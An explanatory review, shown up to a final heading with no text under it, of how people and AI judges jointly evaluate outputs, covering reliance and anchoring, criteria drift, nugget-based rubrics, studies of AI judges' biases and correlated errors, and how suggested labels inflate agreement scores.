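# How People and AI Evaluate Outputs Together: Procedures, Grounds for Reliance, and Responsibility for the Final Judgement

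## What does it mean for people and AI to evaluate together?

*Co-evaluation* is any procedure in which at least one person and one AI system both help assess an output. The output can be a chatbot's answer, a label on a tweet, a scientific paper, a medical scan, a piece of code or a proof. The AI system is usually an *AI judge*, a model (most often a language model) that scores outputs, ranks them, or marks them as pass or fail. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines such a judge by what it receives and what it returns. It receives the item, the criteria, a mode of comparison (one item alone, a pair, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

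In an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. If an AI judge also assessed the answer, it might give it four out of five and comment that the rules are accurate and the wording clear, without mentioning the missing deadline.

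That third verdict is invented but realistic. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single error and asked eight designs of AI judge to score both. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detection improved, but only partly, when the AI first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one. Fox and colleagues work for an evaluation company. They tested only medical notes, so applying their results to a chatbot about benefits is an inference.

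The agency now has three verdicts and can act on only one. That one is the *final judgement*, whoever or whatever contributed to it. To learn how good its raters are, the agency also needs a *reference label*, the verdict it treats as correct when it scores them. Here the label depends on what the chatbot was for, and Tallam argues that someone in authority has to decide this before anyone counts passes. Agreement can't stand in for that decision, since five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree perfectly. (In measurement science, consistency is reliability, and measuring the right thing is validity.)

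Suppose the agency settles on "fail". If the second reviewer sees the AI's four out of five and switches to a pass, the reviewer has shown *reliance*, which means letting an AI's output change or settle one's own verdict. This is also *over-reliance*, because the AI was wrong. If the AI had caught the missing deadline and the first reviewer had ignored the warning, that would be *under-reliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and one's own first verdict is wrong, and keeping that verdict when it is right and the AI is wrong. *Anchoring* occurs when a verdict someone has already seen pulls their own verdict towards it. A person and an AI show *complementarity* when they make fewer errors together than either would alone.

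Under *confidence-based routing*, the agency accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. *Criteria drift* is the change in a rater's standards that comes from grading outputs. For example, the first reviewer may not consider deadlines at the start of the week but insist on them after grading forty answers.

### Five arrangements

People and AI judges can divide the work in many ways, but most procedures are one of these five or a mixture of them.

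| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who sees what | Who gives the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks the AI's verdict | The AI | The person sees the output and the AI's verdict, often with reasons | The person, by accepting or rejecting |
| The AI advises before the person decides | The AI | The person sees the output and the advice | The person |
| Both judge independently | Neither needs to; each works without the other | Each sees only the output until both have finished | A rule that combines or routes the verdicts, or a person who compares them |
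| People write the criteria and the AI applies them | People | The AI sees the output and the criteria; people see results, often only a sample | The AI, case by case, under a standard that people set |
| The AI comments on a person's review | The person | The AI sees the output and the review; the person then sees the comments | The person, who may revise |

Much of this classification comes from research on search engines, where someone has to judge which documents are relevant to each query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes a spectrum from purely human judgement, through AI assistance and human verification, to full automation. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) gives a more detailed list, with rough percentages for the human and AI shares, and adds a category for AI that judges better than people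 do.

The first two rows are easy to confuse. In the first, the AI has already reached a verdict, which stands if the person simply agrees. In the second, the AI may supply only a summary or a recommendation, and there is no verdict until the person gives one. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, draw a similar line between oversight, where the AI decides and a person supervises, and decision support, where the AI recommends and a person decides. They want supervisors tested on how many errors they catch and how long their attention lasts, and decision-makers on how well they override bad advice.

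*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that uses the third arrangement. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows them the AI's beside it, with the differences marked. This keeps the AI's evaluation from anchoring the reviewer's first verdict, but it means doing the work twice.

The fourth arrangement is the one that can handle large numbers of outputs. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, GPT-4.1 applied 41,180 criteria from physicians' rubrics to 3,474 summaries, one criterion per request. On a separate set of answers, however, its grades matched physicians' own only moderately, with a macro-F1 of 0.707 (the maximum is 1, and "met" and "not met" carry equal weight). *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends that the expert state a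 criterion before the AI suggests anything, and that the AI do only narrow tasks that somebody can check directly.

The closest evidence for the fifth arrangement in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan on writing, not reviewing. Non-experts came close to expert quality with the help of an AI that acted as a "sounding board", giving feedback on their own drafts. When the AI did the main writing instead, experts did worse because its text anchored them.

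### Why not use people alone?

Cost is the obvious reason. Faggioli and colleagues report that assessors for TREC-8, a search-engine evaluation campaign, spent more than 700 hours on some 86,000 documents, for about $15,000, or 17 cents a document. Expert work costs more. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour.

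People's judgements can also get worse as they go on. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which looks like inattention. But the strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The annotators were students, and the later batches coincided with deadlines and exams, so the effect of fatigue is hard to separate from that of a busy schedule.

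Even fresh, careful experts disagree. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers marked short answers right or wrong and agreed on 87% of them. They typically disagreed about answers that, as in the chatbot case, were partly right but left out something important or added something false.

### Why not use AI judges alone?

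AI judges cost little enough to use in panels, but a panel is less reliable than its size suggests because its members often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

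By the same measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. That comparison probably favours people, because the reference label was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, so any systematic difference between models and people counts as an error the models share. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.5 independent ones, and mixing model families did not remove the problem.

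AI judges also favour text that reads like a model's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 36% for human judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports the same preference when models judge summaries, including those written by models smaller than the judge.

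It is less clear whether a judge favours its own model in particular. Żatuchin found no detectable effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions from practising physicians and found a large effect. All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. Both results can be right, because Żatuchin's models compared descriptions written from the same facts, whereas an answer to a medical question reflects what a model's training has led it to treat as true. A model that recommends a certain treatment when it answers will tend to reward that treatment when it grades. Some of what Ansari and colleagues measured may therefore be consistency rather than favouritism, but a hospital that lets a model grade itself gets an inflated figure in either case.

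An AI judge without an answer key can accept many wrong answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong answers they graded about solar-cell materials. These were far from the strongest models of 2026, so the result is better read as a warning about small models as judges than about AI judges in general.

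### The case for leaving evaluation to the AI

None of this proves that a person belongs in the procedure, because a person who can overrule a more accurate AI can make the result worse. Some evidence suggests that AI judges can already be more accurate than people. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader scored a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians. Individual physicians, scored against their colleagues, averaged 0.904. The two figures use slightly different reference labels, so the grader's lead is tentative, but it seems safe to say that the grader is about as good as a physician at that task.

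Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a formal check in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how closely the AI and that person match the remaining annotators. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. According to *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), three annotators and 50 to 100 examples are enough to run the test. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, reports that the AI passed on both grading tasks, with average scores of 0.89 against 0.81 for the graduate students on one and 0.90 against 0.89 on the other.

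The weak point of such tests is that they reward agreement with people, so an AI judge loses marks when it is right and people are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 26 items from HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up claims, on which two AI judges both contradicted the official label. Auditors sided with the judges on 24 of them, though the auditors belonged to the study's own team and looked at a selected set. Still, the result means that human reference labels can hide an AI judge's advantage as well as expose its faults.

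How far AI can replace human raters seems to depend on the criteria. In *MKA* (2026), which used objective checks such as computed values and required fields, an AI grader agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) supports substitution where stakes are low and what is being measured is well defined, but would keep expert ratings as the standard for matters like safety or mental health. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) advises a fresh check for every new task, which is probably right, though tedious.

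### The case for evaluating the team

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI researchers mostly ask whether a machine can do a task instead of a person, and that benchmarks built on that question steer developers towards replacing people. These benchmarks give no credit for skills that matter in a partner, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's solo accuracy could lower the performance of the human-AI team, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

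One proposal is for researchers to evaluate people and AI as teams, measuring the quality of the joint result, the effects on the person (learning, mental effort and appropriate reliance) and how smoothly the two work together. Benchmarks of the AI alone would remain a cheap first screen, followed by tests with simulated users and, for systems close to deployment, trials with real participants. Proponents concede that human trials are slow, costly and noisy, and suggest shared testing platforms and standard experimental designs to address this. They would use simulations only in early rounds because simulated users probably under-represent fatigue and bias.

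The paper is about evaluating AI in general, not grading. But its argument also applies to grading, because a reviewer with an AI judge is a human-AI team, and an agency can't tell from the judge's accuracy alone how well its reviewers will do with it. The paper offers no new experiment to show that teams grade better, and its worries about jobs and human agency, whatever their merit, have no bearing on whether the chatbot's answer deserved a pass. It also conflicts with the case for automation less than it might seem to. The first benchmark it sketches, on real software problems, would compare people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team, so it would show whether the AI does best by itself.

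### Correct, justified, answerable

Suppose the agency's final judgement on the chatbot's answer is a pass. That verdict is incorrect because of the missing deadline, but someone could still have been justified in accepting it. *Justified acceptance* means accepting a verdict on adequate grounds. An official who trusted a reviewer and an AI judge with long, good records on similar answers may have had such grounds. A reviewer who failed the answer on a coin toss would have reached the correct verdict without adequate grounds.

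The citizen who missed the deadline wants to know who answers for it. *Responsibility* means being open to moral praise or blame, and *liability* means being legally bound to bear a penalty or pay for harm. The candidates include the reviewer who signed, the official who approved criteria that never mentioned dates, and the company that sold the AI judge. The agency might owe compensation even if none of its staff deserved blame, and a careless reviewer might deserve blame for a correct verdict that harmed nobody.

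## Who should set the criteria, and who should apply them?

An AI judge needs criteria before it can grade thousands of a chatbot's answers. Reviewers who write the criteria alone may overlook something important, such as whether an answer gives the application deadline. An AI can draft criteria in seconds, but a model that omits the deadline from an answer may well omit it from the criteria too. Most tools let people make the final decision on the criteria and have the AI do most of the grading. Their designers disagree about whether people should see the AI's suggestions before forming their own views.

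### How EvalGen works

EvalGen, described in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's outputs for a particular prompt. GPT-4 usually goes first, reading the prompt and suggesting criteria in plain English, such as a word limit or a friendly tone. The developer then edits, deletes or adds criteria. Developers can also write their own from the start, or grade a few outputs first. GPT-4 then writes several candidate pass/fail checks for each criterion. Having several helps because any one of them may contain a bug or misread the criterion. A word limit can be checked with a few lines of code, while a friendly tone needs a prompt for an AI judge.

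While the candidate checks run, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad. EvalGen picks the sample by alternating between outputs that look bad and outputs that look fine according to those checks. When the researchers drew 16 outputs at random instead, the quality of the final checks varied widely between draws. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's marks, and a report card shows how close the match is.

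The report card uses two measures. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. Suppose the agency marks 30 of its chatbot's answers, 10 as bad and 20 as good. If the checks fail 6 of the bad answers and 2 of the good ones, coverage is 6/10, or 0.6, and the false failure rate is 2/20, or 0.1. EvalGen combines coverage C and false failure rate F into an alignment score, 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F), which here comes to 0.72.

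Now the agency adds a check that fails any answer without a date. It catches two more bad answers, but it also fails two good answers about schemes that have no deadline. Coverage and alignment both rise to 0.8, and the false failure rate rises to 0.2. The check was worth adding despite the extra false failures. Because one failed check is enough to fail an answer, adding a check can never lower coverage or the false failure rate, and a long list of suggested criteria will tend to raise both.

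Shankar and colleagues tested whether human input at the criteria stage helps by comparing EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system that chooses its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with the same false failure rate. On 84 summaries of medical conversations the two systems tied, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE needed five. Some of SPADE's checks were for things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone.

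This is decent evidence that people should choose the criteria, but it doesn't show that the resulting checks were good. Both systems rejected 39% of the good product descriptions and missed two thirds of the bad medical summaries. The researchers also both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so the criteria were unlikely to miss anything they cared about.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Seven of the nine asked for the AI's suggestions before they had formally graded anything. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well these reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. Participants were less happy with the final checks. When they rated, from 1 to 7,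 whether the checks matched their grades, the median was 4 and one person gave a 1.

The main reason was that they were still unsure what they were grading for. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what those criteria are as they grade. One participant said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

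More grading did not always help. Two participants wanted "no hashtags" but meant different things. One didn't want the model to extract Nike if it appeared in the tweet only as "#Nike", while the other was happy with Nike as long as the hash sign was gone. Both got the same check, which looked for the hash sign. It suited the second participant, but more grades could not have fixed it for the first, because every candidate check looked for the hash sign too.

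Drift is a serious problem for a rubric that people fix in advance and never revisit, because the rubric lacks whatever they would have added after reading some outputs. Drift also makes the reference labels inconsistent, since early and late grades reflect different standards, and a check tuned to match them all fits neither standard well. One participant twice gave failing grades to outputs that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. If criteria depend on the outputs people happen to see, a rubric that suited last year's chatbot may not suit its replacement.

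Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep refining as new cases come in. Their study can't establish this, because it observed nine people in sessions of about an hour. It also raises the harder question of whether drift makes criteria better. A reviewer may notice after forty answers that the chatbot keeps omitting deadlines, and so learn something about the task. But a reviewer may also read forty vague answers and decide that vagueness is acceptable, which makes the chatbot's usual output the standard. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most" could be either kind of drift.

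### Nuggets

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, would have people mark what matters before they see any AI suggestion. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* rejects two common ways of involving people. In the first, people correct verdicts the AI has already given, and those verdicts may anchor them. Dietz's shorter essay, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, adds that developers often feed the corrected verdicts back to the AI judge as examples, which passes the anchoring on to the judge. In the second, people grade outputs without help. This avoids anchoring, but they have to reduce a long answer to a single score, which is tiring and hard to do consistently.

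Dietz's alternative relies on *nuggets*, small pieces of information that a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. Search-engine researchers have used them for about two decades, but matching nuggets to answers by hand was too slow for the method to be widely adopted. A language model can now do the matching. The expert decides what the nuggets are and classes each one as "must have", "should have" or "avoid".

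Dietz's worked example concerns the avocado trade. The expert first reads answers from several AI systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden to prevent favouritism. Before the AI suggests anything, the expert highlights a statement in one answer that the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups and law-enforcement issues, and types the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".

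The expert then clicks a button, and the AI turns the highlighted text and the note into one question about how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and policing problems in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording. A second button, "Check Impact", shows which answers would match the nugget, with quotations and a grade from 1 (merely on topic) to 5 (fully covered). A system code-named "maple" gets a 4 for a passage that links criminal groups to avocado production and mentions the killing of politicians.

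The passage on display does not mention rising demand, which was the point of the expert's note. An expert who cares about the cause could tighten the question, and one who only cares about the crime could loosen it. Nothing will match if the question is too specific, but if it is too general, every decent answer will match and the nugget won't separate the good systems from the rest. Once the nuggets are ready, the AI matches all of them to all the answers and ranks the systems. The expert can change the weights, look at one nugget on its own, and check that the systems at the bottom do leave out useful information.

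Under this procedure, every criterion traces back to something a person did, whether highlighting a passage, writing a note, choosing a category or editing a question. Whether this makes the person morally responsible for the result is a separate question. Nuggets should also help catch the kind of omissions that Fox and colleagues' AI judges often missed. If "states the application deadline" is a must-have nugget, the judge has to look for the deadline, and if it reports the deadline missing, someone can check.

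All of this is plausible, but the paper presents only a prototype with an online demonstration. It reports no user study or comparison with other methods, and there seems to be no published test of the tool so far. So it's unclear whether experts who use it choose better criteria than experts who start from an AI's list, or how much longer they take. Time could be a real obstacle because nuggets, as Dietz notes, don't carry over from one question to another, so 50 test questions need 50 sets of nuggets.

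Dietz also argues that the impact preview prevents criteria drift, because experts discover problems with a nugget while writing it. That probably works for ambiguous wording, such as the hashtag rule, but it won't help with a kind of failure that first appears in later answers. And since the experts read AI outputs before they write anything, the outputs can still shape their standards, even though the AI's suggestions can't.

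### What experts, users and models ask for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing AI outputs affects the criteria for judging them. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests to an AI, such as one for breakfast advice, and wrote criteria for a good response. Participants then read three AI responses to each request and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same.

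The dietitians wrote criteria that someone could check against a nutrition label. One wanted the AI to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. Lay people cared more about layout, plain language and cost. The models mostly restated the request, with criteria such as a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar. Before seeing any responses, the models wrote an average of 10 criteria about dietary information and the dietitians wrote 5. But the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions to the user, while the models wrote none.

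After reading the responses, people added criteria about what was missing or wrong, while models tended to add criteria that described what the responses already contained. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling because a response had recommended them; the models had not flagged those recommendations. Sometimes the models' criteria contradicted the experts' outright. One model's criterion required the response to explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the steps that followed.

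After reading the responses, all three groups of people also started to ask for features they had just seen, such as headings, bullet points and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about formatting before reading the responses and an average of 1.4 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues wonder how much of this is genuine drift and how much is *overfitting*, in which criteria fit the examples at hand too closely to work elsewhere.

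They therefore recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs later if the budget allows. This conflicts with Dietz's procedure, in which experts read outputs first because people find it hard to list everything that matters without examples. Szymanski and colleagues' order looks safer because it records what experts want before the outputs can influence them, and still lets them add what they missed. But neither group has tested its procedure, and Szymanski and colleagues did not check whether any of the criteria led to more accurate grading. They also used models from 2024 and deliberately simple prompts, so current models might write more specific criteria.

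People sometimes change their criteria, or switch to a different AI judge, to get verdicts they agree with. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for news summaries, answers from a human-resources chatbot, and an inclusive invitation to an office Christmas party. The participants could run an AI judge, look at its verdicts and explanations, and revise as often as they liked, and they ran 131 evaluations in all. When they scored outputs one at a time rather than comparing pairs, 37% of their changes made a criterion more specific and 18% swapped the AI judge for another model.

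Some of the criteria became too specific to reuse. One participant's test of a good summary was whether it described a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date, which works for only one news article. Other participants disagreed about what a criterion meant. Some thought an "inclusive" invitation should name every winter holiday, others thought it should name none, and one took inclusiveness to mean a $40 limit on gifts. An AI judge could apply any of these definitions faithfully, but someone has to choose one first.

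Some participants changed their own expected verdicts to match the AI's, often after reading its explanations. They may have been right to. One said the AI had applied the participant's own criterion more accurately than the participant had. But agreement between a person and an AI judge can rise because the criteria improved, because the person found a judge whose verdicts were closer to their own, or because the person gave in. An agency that reads a report card showing only agreement can't tell why it rose.

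### Does it help to let the AI propose criteria?

Supporters of AI-suggested criteria say that they remind people of things they would have missed. Dietz objects that they make evaluation circular. If similar models write the answers and the criteria, both can miss the same things. For example, an answer that leaves out a deadline can get full marks because the rubric doesn't check for one.

There is little evidence that models' suggestions add anything. EvalGen's users liked them, but the comparison with SPADE tested criteria that people had chosen against fully automatic ones, not people who had suggestions against people who had none. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the models did make one small addition by raising a theme that neither the teachers nor the former students mentioned, tailoring an explanation to the individual student.

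The evidence is better on what happens when an AI writes the criteria alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. Annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task from its instructions, without seeing the answers. AI judges then picked the better answer using either their own criteria or the annotators'. With their own criteria, the best judges were right about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human criteria raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

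The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues picked hard pairs, many of which had a worse answer that was longer or more polished. But it doesn't seem to be closing by itself. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the same test, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own criteria, hardly better than a smaller open-weight model's 59.0%. With human criteria, the smaller model scored 83.1%.

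Sun and colleagues then nearly closed the gap without asking anyone to write criteria. They started with about 36,600 existing pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. For each pair, an AI proposed criteria that would tell the two answers apart, rather than criteria for a good answer in general. The system then learned a weight for each criterion and which kinds of request it suited. To compare two answers, the system multiplies each criterion's weight by its relevance to the request and by a number that shows which answer the criterion favours and how strongly, then adds up the results. The AI proposed new criteria for pairs that the system still got wrong or only narrowly right. For a new request, the system picks six criteria before it sees any answers. The smaller model scored 82.8% with these, almost the same as with human criteria.

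This result is evidence against banning AI from proposing criteria. The AI wrote every criterion, but people who had never seen those criteria had already decided which answers were better, and their choices determined which criteria were kept. The evaluation was therefore not circular in any damaging way. EvalGen has a similar but weaker filter, because the same developer usually reads the AI's suggestions before grading the outputs, so the suggestions may already have influenced the grades.

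There are two reasons for caution. On safety questions, human criteria still did better, at 92.5% against 83.8%, although with only about 80 such pairs the difference is roughly seven answers. The test also treats human preferences as correct, so a useful criterion that the people behind those preferences never thought of would earn no credit, and reproducing a shared human mistake would count as a success.

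It takes less work to show the AI some human criteria before it writes its own. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up human-written rubrics for similar questions and gives them to the model as examples. The resulting scores tracked those from human rubrics more closely than scores from any other method compared, including extra training on human rubrics. This might reduce the work Dietz's approach requires, since experts could write nuggets for some questions and let an AI extend them to the rest.

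Using a different model to write the criteria may also help a little. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study called GER-Eval, which found that one model's criteria are consistent with each other but differ a good deal from another model's. But different criteria aren't necessarily independent, and Kohli's judges shared many mistakes even though they came from different developers.

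For the agency, the order of work seems to matter more than whether an AI takes part. Its experts should write down what an answer needs before they see outputs or suggestions. They should then read and grade a varied sample of outputs, and record each change to the criteria and the reason for it. An AI should propose additions only after that, and the experts should keep the ones that help separate the answers they graded as good from those they graded as bad. If a criterion changes, someone has to regrade the earlier answers. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and it takes more expert time than accepting a list from an AI.

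### Applying the criteria

There is less disagreement about who should apply the criteria. EvalGen's users wanted ordinary code for anything countable, such as length or format, partly because people are bad at judging whether a text is under 150 words. They wanted an AI judge for vaguer qualities, but trusted it less because they couldn't inspect and fix it as they could a few lines of code. AI can also help people state a vague criterion more precisely. Szymanski and colleagues cite MetricMate, a 2025 tool by Gebreegziabher and others that gives users questions to reflect on as they draft criteria. They add that some criteria should stay broad, because the vagueness shows what people still need to discuss.

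An AI judge can grade badly even when the criteria are good. In 35% of the *EvalAssist* evaluations, the AI judge changed its verdict when the system changed only the order of the options, though the judges were open-weight models that are now old. Even with human criteria, the model in Sun and colleagues' test picked the wrong answer in about one pair in six. Some of those errors may come from misapplied criteria and others from preferences that the criteria didn't capture, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

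## What happens when people see the AI's verdict first?

A person who checks an AI judge's verdict may be anchored by it. This matters because AI judges make mistakes even with good criteria, and having a person check each verdict is the obvious safeguard.

### What suggested labels do to annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much seeing the AI's verdict first influences people's judgements. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions during the Covid pandemic. Five workers annotated each quote, choosing from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

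A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for each quote. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags". Another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. The third saw the form with those labels already highlighted. Everyone could ignore the suggestions.

Annotators were more likely to choose GPT-4's labels when they saw them as suggestions. In the control group, which saw no suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels had the support of a majority of annotators, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them, depending on the format. All five annotators chose GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the form highlighted them.

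The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time probably went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who had seen suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Test questions hidden in the work showed no significant difference in understanding, but they were easy, and nearly everyone had agreed on them in a pilot.

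The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. The control group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, making it their rarest personal motive for vaccination, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though people had reviewed every quote in both.

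### How a model's score becomes inflated

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 using the annotators' labels as the reference. They used *F1*, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and R is *recall*, the share of the correct labels that the model finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its list of suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

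Suppose the AI judge in the chatbot case fails 20 answers. Reviewers who work alone also fail 20, but only 9 answers are on both lists. Precision and recall are both 9/20, so F1 is 0.45. Now suppose the reviewers see the AI's verdicts first. They follow the AI on 14 answers, failing 7 they would have passed and passing 7 they would have failed. The lists now share 16 answers, and F1 rises to 0.8 even though the AI judge hasn't improved.

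The new score is too high if the reviewers were wrong to change their minds, but it may be closer to the truth than the old one if they were right, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Showing annotators the same suggestions also inflates the agreement between them, which researchers often treat as a sign of quality.

Some of the shift in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may have been improvement. People who have to keep 20 labels in mind probably overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project on what a text reveals about its speaker, found several cases in which a language model correctly identified an attribute that annotators had missed. But Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key apart from the crowd's own majority, and the crowd's agreement was low to moderate. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the suggestions, which did change people's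 labels, made those labels more accurate.

An agency can avoid the inflation with fairly little work by having people label a random sample of answers without any AI help and using only that sample to score the AI judge.

### Experts and newer models

The experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and annotators who were not experts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might stick more firmly to their own views. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with experts or current models, but several related studies are relevant.

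Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

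Everyone in that study saw AI suggestions, so it's unclear how many errors people would have made alone. But the task was certainly hard. In one table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's figure, which was correct for a technical reason. The low figures therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the task, not just anchoring.

The best evidence on experts comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 80% when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

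A trial in real clinics found no such effect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received an AI-written assessment, and a classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors who received none. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it is weaker evidence against anchoring on occasional errors, because a doctor who followed one bad assessment in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern.

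### Asking for a first verdict

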